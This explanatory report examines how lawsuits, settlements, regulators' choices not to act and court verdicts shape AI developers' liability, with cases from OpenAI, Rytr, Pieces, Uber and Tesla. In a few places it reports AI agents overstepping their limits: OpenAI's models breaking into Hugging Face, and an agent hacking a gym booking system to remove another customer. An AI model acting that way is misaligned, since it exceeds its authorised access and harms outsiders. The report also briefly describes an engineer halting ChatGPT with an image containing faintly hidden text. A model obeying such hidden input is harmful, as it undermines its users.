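Hugging Face's name was already public, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what its models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence research, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

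Delangue presented the breach as a problem for the whole field. He may also have thought he could get more by asking than by suing, since $100 million is probably far above any loss Hugging Face could have proved. A company that hosts AI models also benefits from good relations with the firms that build them, which may have influenced him, though that is speculation.

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did, filing a complaint in a California state court on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation. LASST does not ask for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

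LASST first has to show that it has the right to sue over a break-in at another organisation. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's could succeed. If it does, a victim's decision not to sue will protect developers less, at least in California. But LASST can't recover Hugging Face's losses, so the suit mostly threatens how OpenAI runs its tests.

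### Why people do not claim

Many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer may never have learned why they lost their place, and few people would hire a lawyer over a missed class anyway.

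Many small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a faulty AI feature costs 100,000 users $40 each, and a class action would have a 50% chance of recovering the full $4 million. The developer's expected liability is $2 million, so a $500,000 fix is worth making. If users have to claim one at a time, almost none will, and the developer has little legal reason to pay for the fix.

Arbitration clauses often have this effect. The terms of many consumer services send disputes to an arbitrator and rule out class actions, a combination the US Supreme Court allowed in 2011. Arbitrators usually work in private and set no precedent. These clauses generally bind only people who accepted the terms, so they would not normally cover an outsider such as Hood. Minors can often cancel their contracts, and states differ on whether a clause binds a dead user's family.

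Claims can also be hard to prove, especially when the harm came about through the victim's own decisions. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice has to show what it wrote and that they would otherwise have acted differently. Other potential claimants may not sue because they depend on the developer. A start-up that builds its product on one company's model, for example, may prefer a discount or a quiet fix to a legal dispute with that company.

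Many injured people never file a claim, even in areas with well-developed liability law. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Those patients at least knew they had been in hospital, whereas a person who loses a job offer because a chatbot invented a criminal record may not know that AI was involved.

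### What a developer can infer from silence

When no one sues, a developer has to look at who the victims are to tell whether they suffered little harm or faced barriers to suing. If they know about the harm, can afford lawyers and have no contract that restricts their right to sue, the absence of a lawsuit is some evidence that the claim is weak or the loss small. It is very little evidence of either if the victims lack money or don't know what happened.

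Hugging Face comes closest to the well-informed victim. Its decision not to sue gives OpenAI some reason to think that a damages claim would be hard to win, although Delangue's public demands suggest he had other aims. The organisations in Anthropic's cases were silent for months only because they had not noticed what had happened. Hood didn't sue because he couldn't afford a trial and had limited damages to claim. His damages were limited partly because OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, and a quick fix can make a reasonable claim not worth bringing.

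A lack of lawsuits can also be temporary. Victims can sue under the federal hacking statute within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so an organisation that learned of an intrusion in July 2026 may be able to sue until mid-2028. A company could be badly wrong to treat the absence of lawsuits in the first few months as proof of low liability.

However, if every disclosure led to a large claim, other developers would have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, then told organisations that might never have found out. By not suing, the victims may therefore help outsiders learn about such failures, but they are left to bear any losses that the developer doesn't offer to cover.

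### Who gets a quick change

Hood, Johansson and Disney had advantages that most complainants lack. Hood was a mayor whose story newspapers around the world wanted to print, yet OpenAI ignored his first letter. Johansson and Disney had fame and money, and each got a change within weeks. An unknown person with a defamation claim as good as Hood's is much less likely to sue, so under the opening calculation the company loses little by ignoring them.

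Blocking a name, the cheapest response to a complaint, can also harm people who never complained. ChatGPT stopped whenever a blocked name came up, even if the user meant someone else with that name. A teacher with a David Mayer in class, for example, could not use it to sort the register. Ars Technica reports that Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, made ChatGPT stop by giving it an image with the name hidden in faint lettering. The block on Hood's name also kept ChatGPT from telling users that he had exposed the bribery.

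The developer mostly leaves these costs out of its calculation. Suppose blocking a name costs the developer $5,000 and other users $25,000 in lost usefulness, while correcting the false answer would cost the developer $20,000 and other users nothing. Correction would cost $10,000 less overall, but the developer saves $15,000 by blocking.

A court that ordered a company to block a name would normally have to explain why, and the company could appeal. OpenAI has not explained why it blocked most of the names on the list, so people who want their own names blocked can't tell what would qualify, and users who think a block goes too far have no reasoning to challenge. The Disney dispute is more useful to other companies because Character.AI publicly described its policy, which is that owners decide how people may use their characters and the company removes what they report. Other chatbot companies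 can copy that rule without waiting for a court to decide whether the law requires it.

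## Government decisions not to sue, or to settle on conditions

Regulators and prosecutors have wide freedom to choose their cases, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. When they take no action against an AI developer, the developer has to guess what that means, as it does when a victim doesn't sue. Unlike most victims, though, officials sometimes publish their reasons, and sometimes ask for something in return for not suing.

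The leading American case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of the drugs, which it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review such a refusal, because an agency must weigh each possible case against its budget and other priorities. Congress can override the presumption by specifying in a statute when an agency must act. The Court left open whether judges could review an agency's decision to stop enforcing a law altogether.

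An injured ChatGPT user has almost no chance of getting a judge to order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to sue OpenAI. But the FTC's inaction doesn't stop a state or a private claimant from suing, or the FTC itself under new leadership. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a developer could face a penalty in late 2031, almost three years after the next president takes office, for something it did in December 2026.

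### The order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to generate false product reviews. The company settled by accepting a consent order, a settlement with a government body that is enforceable as an order. The order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that writes reviews or testimonials. A first deceptive act usually carries no federal fine, but breaking a final FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. A consent order can therefore raise a company's expected liability even if the company pays nothing when it signs.

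In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside its order against Rytr, with the company's consent. It said that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, this was the first time the agency had acted on the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which required it to review all its final orders.

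The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive. According to Reed Smith, the commissioners who dissented in 2024 thought this theory did not fit the case. The agency relied on the same objection when it reversed itself, and by then one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman.

Which reason was decisive matters to other developers. If the complaint was legally defective, a future FTC should not bring a similar one, but if the agency mainly wanted to help the AI industry, its next leaders may have different priorities. No court has tested either reason. Rytr agreed to the change, so nobody with an obvious right to appeal had a motive to do so.

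Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* advises that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair, particularly when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses. Almost any general-purpose chatbot has both, so setting aside the order lowers the federal risk for the whole industry. It helps developers that exaggerate much less, because the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do.

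### Consent orders as a kind of common law

The Rytr order bound only Rytr, but other companies studied it because they are used to learning the FTC's views from such orders. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the agency's privacy settlements work like common law, which judges build up case by case. After more than fifteen years of enforcement, almost every case had ended in a settlement rather than a court decision. Yet privacy lawyers read each new complaint and order closely and advised their clients to follow them.

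Solove and Hartzog thought this was reasonable. The FTC publishes both the complaint and the order, so outsiders can see which conduct it objected to and what it demanded. It also tends to treat similar conduct similarly. Early cases mostly concerned companies that had broken their own privacy promises. Later ones gradually defined adequate data security, much as a series of court rulings might define "reasonable care".

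Critics reply that companies sign these orders to avoid litigation, so no court tests the agency's legal theories. As with a demand letter, giving in can cost less than a defence, even when the company would win. Even a hundred such orders would therefore show only what the FTC wants, not whether the law requires it. Gus Hurwitz similarly argued in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that the process lacks the contest between opposing parties that makes common law worth following.

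Two companies that fought the FTC in court got different results. In 2015, in the FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court agreed that poor data security can be an unfair practice. The judges added that earlier consent orders, which involve no admission of liability, were of little use in working out what the statute requires. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what that meant. Many companies had already signed orders with similar wording.

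So Solove and Hartzog were probably right about how companies behave, and the critics were probably right about how much legal authority the orders have. The orders also differ from common law in how they can be undone. Three commissioners voted for the Rytr case in 2024, and two were enough to undo it fifteen months later, whereas a court that abandons a precedent normally has to explain why in a case that two sides have argued.

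### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. When it wanted to restructure that arm in 2024, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and either could have gone to court to block the plan.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI revised the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection"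 in October 2025, after more than a year of review. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

Bonta's office had signed a memorandum with OpenAI the day before the announcement. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained these terms, among others:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | OpenAI's own directors sit on the committee, which already had this power |
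| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors judge what the mission requires |
| The committee's chair | The chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings | Only one other nonprofit director has to be separate from the company's board |
| Information | Senior staff will meet the attorney general's office every quarter | The two sides set the agenda together |
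| Major changes | 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California | The memorandum gives the state no express veto |
| Teenagers | OpenAI will continue to reduce risks to teens and others | It names no measure or standard |

The memorandum largely preserves the most striking of these terms, the power to halt a release, which the committee has had since September 2024. OpenAI must notify the state before making material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need permission. The rule about directors probably matters more, because it is in the company's founding documents and gives a director who wants to delay a profitable model a legal reason to do so.

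Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the states had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a "substantial improvement" over the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It is sensible to judge the safety committee the same way, since its power to stop a release is worth little if it never uses it. However, the prospect of a refusal might lead staff to delay a risky model themselves.

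Other developers can't infer much about their own liability from these terms. OpenAI accepted them to complete a transaction it badly wanted, not because anyone had shown that it had harmed a user. The two states had this leverage only because a charity owned the business. A developer that started as an ordinary company would not need their permission to restructure.

The promise not to object was also narrow. Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and by its terms the memorandum does not affect any other litigation. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none" in the last paragraph, and he used those rights thirteen months later.

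### Texas and Pieces Technologies

A state can also close an investigation in return for promises. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records. Such software can hallucinate, or make things up, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas concluded that this figure was "likely inaccurate" and might violate the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024).

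In late August 2024, Texas asked a court to approve its settlement with Pieces, an "assurance of voluntary compliance". The state released its claims over Pieces' accuracy figures (Holland & Knight, 2024). In return, Pieces had to disclose what its advertised rate meant and how it had calculated it, or hire an independent auditor (Healthcare IT News, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). The terms last five years. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, Healthcare Dive reports, said in a release that this was not a financial settlement.

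The disclosure requirement is demanding because such a low error rate is very hard to measure. If the rate means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. A doctor who took two minutes over each would need 10,000 hours. A company that publishes its method has to reveal whether it did checking on this scale, and many would rather advertise a higher error rate.

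The Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) presented the settlement as a response to false and misleading statements. Pieces objected that the release misrepresented the assurance it had signed. In a statement that Alder printed, the company said the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and deals only with how the company reports hallucination rates.

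The assurance filed in court leaves a company free to sell software with a high error rate, provided it describes the rate honestly. Honest error rates are useful to hospitals, which can choose better software if they can compare the figures. But a developer could comply fully by changing its advertisements and leaving the software as it was. Other companies were more likely to read the press release than the filing, and from the press release alone they might think that Texas had punished an unsafe medical product.

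An assurance isn't an admission under Texas law, so a patient harmed by a faulty summary couldn't use it to prove that Pieces was at fault. But it makes a second case easier for the state, because breaching it counts as initial evidence that the company broke the law.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled privately with her family soon after and ended its testing in the state, as Fortune (2019) reported. A civil settlement can't prevent a criminal charge, so prosecutors still had to decide whether to bring one.

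The case went to Yavapai County because the local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the county attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) notes that her office did not explain further. Polk recommended investigating the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, further. Vasquez's job was to take over if the system failed. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received probation.

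Eight months after Polk's letter, federal crash investigators published a fuller account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It identified Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to trust the automation, all because of an "inadequate safety culture". The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the driver. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

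Those findings don't mean that Polk was wrong, because criminal negligence requires a much worse failure than ordinary negligence, and prosecutors have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Without her reasons, however, another company can't tell whether she thought Uber's conduct was acceptable, thought that only the driver's conduct was criminal, or doubted that she could prove a case against a corporation. Each reason would have different implications for how to test an AI system. The safest inference, which rests on only one case, is that a company may escape prosecution after a death that a human operator was supposed to prevent.

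Uber did change its practices. It told the investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. In 2020 it also promised to publish more safety information, which Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, described as the company's first major attempt to answer the investigators' criticism. The settlement and the fear of prosecution may have contributed, but the agency's public criticism seems to have had a clearer effect than either, though the agency can't fine anyone and federal law bars claimants from using its final report as evidence in a damages suit.

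### When states decide to sue

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, a day after the company's settlements with the five families became public. The families could give up only their own claims, so the settlements did not protect the company from the state. Pennsylvania sued the company later in the year over characters that posed as licensed medical professionals. The company's bankruptcy in October pauses private suits like the families' but generally not a state's action to enforce its consumer laws, though a state that wins money must still seek payment alongside the other creditors. Many states also made demands about user data in the bankruptcy. Moen's survey found no substantive ruling in a state's case by late October.

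OpenAI has faced many more suits. Florida sued first, on 1 June, after an investigation that its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had widened to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued nine days later, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

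California sued OpenAI in November. The complaint accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The same attorney general's office had agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The lawsuit did not break that promise, which covered only one transaction, but it shows that the memorandum should not have been read as a sign that California was satisfied with OpenAI's safety.

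#### The claims

The October suits rest on state consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), so the problem of models breaking into other people's computers has also reached the courts through these suits.

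The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) notes that Iowa's petition cites suits by bereaved parents. A family's complaint can therefore raise a developer's liability before any judge has ruled on it, because a state can use it to build its own case.

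Consumer protection claims avoid some of the difficulties in the families' cases. A state has to show that OpenAI misled people about something important, such as how safe ChatGPT is for children, but it usually doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that the chatbot caused a particular death. Many of these laws also let the state collect a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 under California's unfair competition law. If a court counted one violation for each of a million accounts, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, even without proof of any injury. Judges have wide discretion over the number of violations and the size of the penalty, and they often award far less than the maximum.

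Florida and California also argue that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. States have used this theory against makers of lead paint and opioids. A California appeals court largely upheld it against paint companies in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The theory is therefore a more serious threat to OpenAI in some states than in others.

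#### OpenAI's defences and the rulings so far

OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It told reporters that teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teen users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The states' main complaint concerns the small number of vulnerable users who may spend hours on ChatGPT, and these figures don't show what happens to them.

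In private suits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it isn't liable for criminals' use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The product argument would help little against a claim that OpenAI misled consumers, but the argument about criminals' use could help more, at least where a state blames ChatGPT for violence by its users.

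The only reported ruling in these state suits concerns where Florida's case will be heard. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide fault, but it puts the questions of Florida law before courts that can settle them for the state.

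Uthmeier then asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He argues that the company cannot regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). No decision on the request was known by early December. A state trial judge may well hesitate to control research in California. But either side could immediately appeal an order granting or refusing the injunction, whereas a company that loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait to appeal. Florida's request could therefore produce a binding ruling sooner than the families' suits.

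#### The Meta settlement as a model

No state had announced a settlement with OpenAI by early December. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026 ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the allegations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta, and suggest that the deal may have made the attorneys general more eager to pursue similar cases.

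Meta's settlement amount is a poor guide to what OpenAI might pay, because Meta settled during a trial, after years of discovery, and faced far more opponents. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. California has since joined the states suing OpenAI, which makes the group less partisan.

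The conditions of a settlement may matter more than the money. Levy reports that after Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted a costly restriction loses business if its rivals don't face the same one, so a settlement can lead a defendant to support rules for the whole industry. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this problem, since it told the states it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

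### Federal pressure on state AI laws

While the states were preparing these cases, the federal government was trying to limit what states could do about AI. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

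An executive order can't cancel a state law. Either Congress has to override it by statute, or a court has to find that it conflicts with the constitution or an existing federal law. But the threat of a challenge can delay a state law, as happened in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court paused enforcement before the act took effect, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The legislature then replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

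A company that had spent money preparing for the original act got little legal benefit from doing so, while one that waited saved the expense. If this happened often enough, developers would learn to delay complying with any new AI law until it survives a challenge. Waiting would be risky, because a pause in enforcement can end, and a court may let the state enforce the law after all.

The suits against OpenAI are less exposed to this pressure because they rely mostly on consumer protection and nuisance laws that apply to every industry, while the executive order targets laws about AI. Even the federal legislation the order proposed would have left states free to protect children. Developers therefore have a firmer legal reason to spend their safety budgets on protecting teenage users than on testing for the kind of discrimination that Colorado's first act covered, regardless of which problem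 does more harm.

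## How court judgments and official guidance differ from informal rules

A settlement, a threat to sue or a decision not to sue can, within months, change how much a developer expects to pay. A court judgment usually takes years, but it binds the parties, and most of the evidence behind it is public. The table compares how these outcomes and official guidance usually work in the United States.

| Outcome | Whom it binds | Are the reasons and facts public? | Speed | How someone can undo it | Cost |
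|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | The parties, and lower courts too if an appeals court rules on a point of law | Mostly, though juries normally give no reasons | Years | An appeal, a later court or a new statute | Years of legal fees on both sides, plus any award |
| Official guidance | Nobody, unless a statute or contract adopts it | The reasons are. Facts about one company rarely are | Months to a few years | The agency revises or withdraws it | Public money to write it, and companies' costs if they follow it |
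| Settlement | The parties, including class members who stay in | Seldom, except in class actions and government cases | Months to a few years | The parties rarely can, but other companies can ignore it | The payment, plus legal fees so far |
| Threat that never becomes a suit | Nobody, unless the two sides sign something | Only if one side talks | Days to months | The company reverses its change | Some letters and the change itself |
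| Non-enforcement | Normally nobody | Sometimes the reasons, rarely all the facts | Months to years | New officials bring a case | Little, apart from answering investigators |

Tesla has been through most of these with one product, its driver-assistance system Autopilot. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road.

### Tesla's settlements and the Benavides verdict

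In 2023 Tesla won the first trial over a death that claimants blamed on Autopilot. According to Fortune (2023), the survivors' lawyers argued that a manufacturing defect made Micah Lee's car swerve off a California freeway into a tree. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on. Tesla won a second California trial the same year.

Tesla settled other cases, including one with the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his car hit a highway barrier, apparently while he was playing a game on his phone. The company settled in April 2024, a day before the trial, for a sum that the court papers did not disclose (Fortune (2024)). Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla had settled at least four such cases before trial by August 2025. A competitor could learn from this record that juries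 tended to blame the driver and that Tesla still paid some families, but not how much they got or which parts of Autopilot Tesla's lawyers least wanted to defend.

The case that ended differently arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. She died, and he was badly hurt.

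A federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) dates the verdict to 1 August 2025. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone.

Both sides had passed up a settlement. Tesla refused one of $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Refusing turned out to be more expensive only because of the punitive damages, since Tesla's share of the compensation came to less than $60 million. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Galanter's one-shotter takes the money, but these claimants don't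 fit his model well because a defendant can't easily buy silence from people who are suing partly in order to speak.

### What the case made public

A few weeks before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom listed the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car. A strikeout switched Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did. Tesla recorded this and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Under the owner's manual, drivers were supposed to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on anywhere, including the country road where he crashed.

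Other facts in the order help Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit. He knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. The claimants' experts accepted that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers not using Autopilot have run the same stop sign.

New evidence at the trial included a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla told the claimants for years that it didn't have this data. In October 2024 a hacker working for them found it on a copy of the car's computer, and Tesla later said in court that it had been on its servers all along. A video made from the data showed the car detecting the Tahoe from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning then might not have saved anyone. I think the strikeouts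 are stronger evidence of a bad design than the snapshot, since Tesla had three months to act on them.

Bloom at first found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately failed to produce the data, though she made the company pay for recovering it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

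A settlement on the eve of trial would have left Bloom's order on the public record but kept out the video and most of the testimony. Because the case went to trial, other developers can check their own products for the same weaknesses, some of which could occur in a chatbot. A chatbot that shows a suicidal user a helpline number and then carries on as before is somewhat like a strikeout that the driver can clear in seconds.

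### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. No decision was known as of early December.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which trade groups for insurers and internet companies joined, gives the fullest version of the business case against the verdict. The claimants had argued that the car also needed a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. It also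 points out that braking for objects outside the lane can make a car stop for no reason and get hit from behind. More broadly, the Chamber worries about hindsight, and argues that if Tesla is liable for offering some driver assistance but not more, a cautious manufacturer might offer none.

I find the point about braking convincing. The argument about incentives is weaker, because a company can also respond to such a verdict by making the feature harder to misuse, which is what the claimants wanted.

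The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, and the parties disagree about whether to count the whole $129 million or only Tesla's $42.6 million share. Using Tesla's share would reduce the punitive award to $127.7 million and the total Tesla owes to $170.3 million. The Chamber also argues that the Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would make the total about $85 million. Without any punitive damages, Tesla would owe only the $42.6 million.

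Tesla also has a helpful precedent in *Tesla v. Banner*. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court held that the family of another driver who died using Autopilot could not seek punitive damages, because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Florida's trial courts must follow that ruling, and federal judges applying Florida law normally do too, unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

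The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI five weeks earlier.

### How Tesla handled the next claims

After the verdict, Tesla settled at least three more Autopilot cases before a jury could hear them. The first was over the death of Jovani Maldonado, 15, when a Tesla hit his family's car in California. The family's lawyer, Brett Schreiber, had also won the Benavides case, and told Thadani and Siddiqui that he meant to ask the next jury for more than a billion dollars. Tesla settled in September 2025, about a month before the trial (Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2025). Within days, it settled a second California case, over a crash in December 2019 (FreightWaves' *Tesla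 settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*).

In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose car had hit a fire truck parked across a California highway with its lights flashing. The trial was less than two months away, according to Carscoops.

It is unclear whether the verdict made Tesla pay more or settle more often, because the sums are secret and Tesla was already settling such cases before August 2025. *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit* (Sri, 2026) reports that Tesla settled with the Banner family days before the Benavides trial began. The verdict is also a poor guide to many of these claims because the victims in Benavides were bystanders. In most states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault gets nothing, a limit discussed in *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law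 School, 2025). California has no such cutoff, so a driver there could still recover a third of the loss. Of the claims whose facts are clear, the Maldonados' is the closest to Benavides because nobody in their car was using Autopilot.

A regulator seems to have caused Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot" from its marketing in California. In May 2025 the judge in the Mendoza case called the name "plausibly misleading", but that only allowed the claim to continue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025)). That December, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had broken the law. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name, and so avoided a suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

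### What a jury can hear about earlier settlements and fixes

Federal Rule of Evidence 408 bars a party from using a settlement, an offer to settle or a statement made in negotiations to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. A lawyer can still mention a settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased, rebutting an accusation of undue delay, or proving an attempt to obstruct a criminal investigation.

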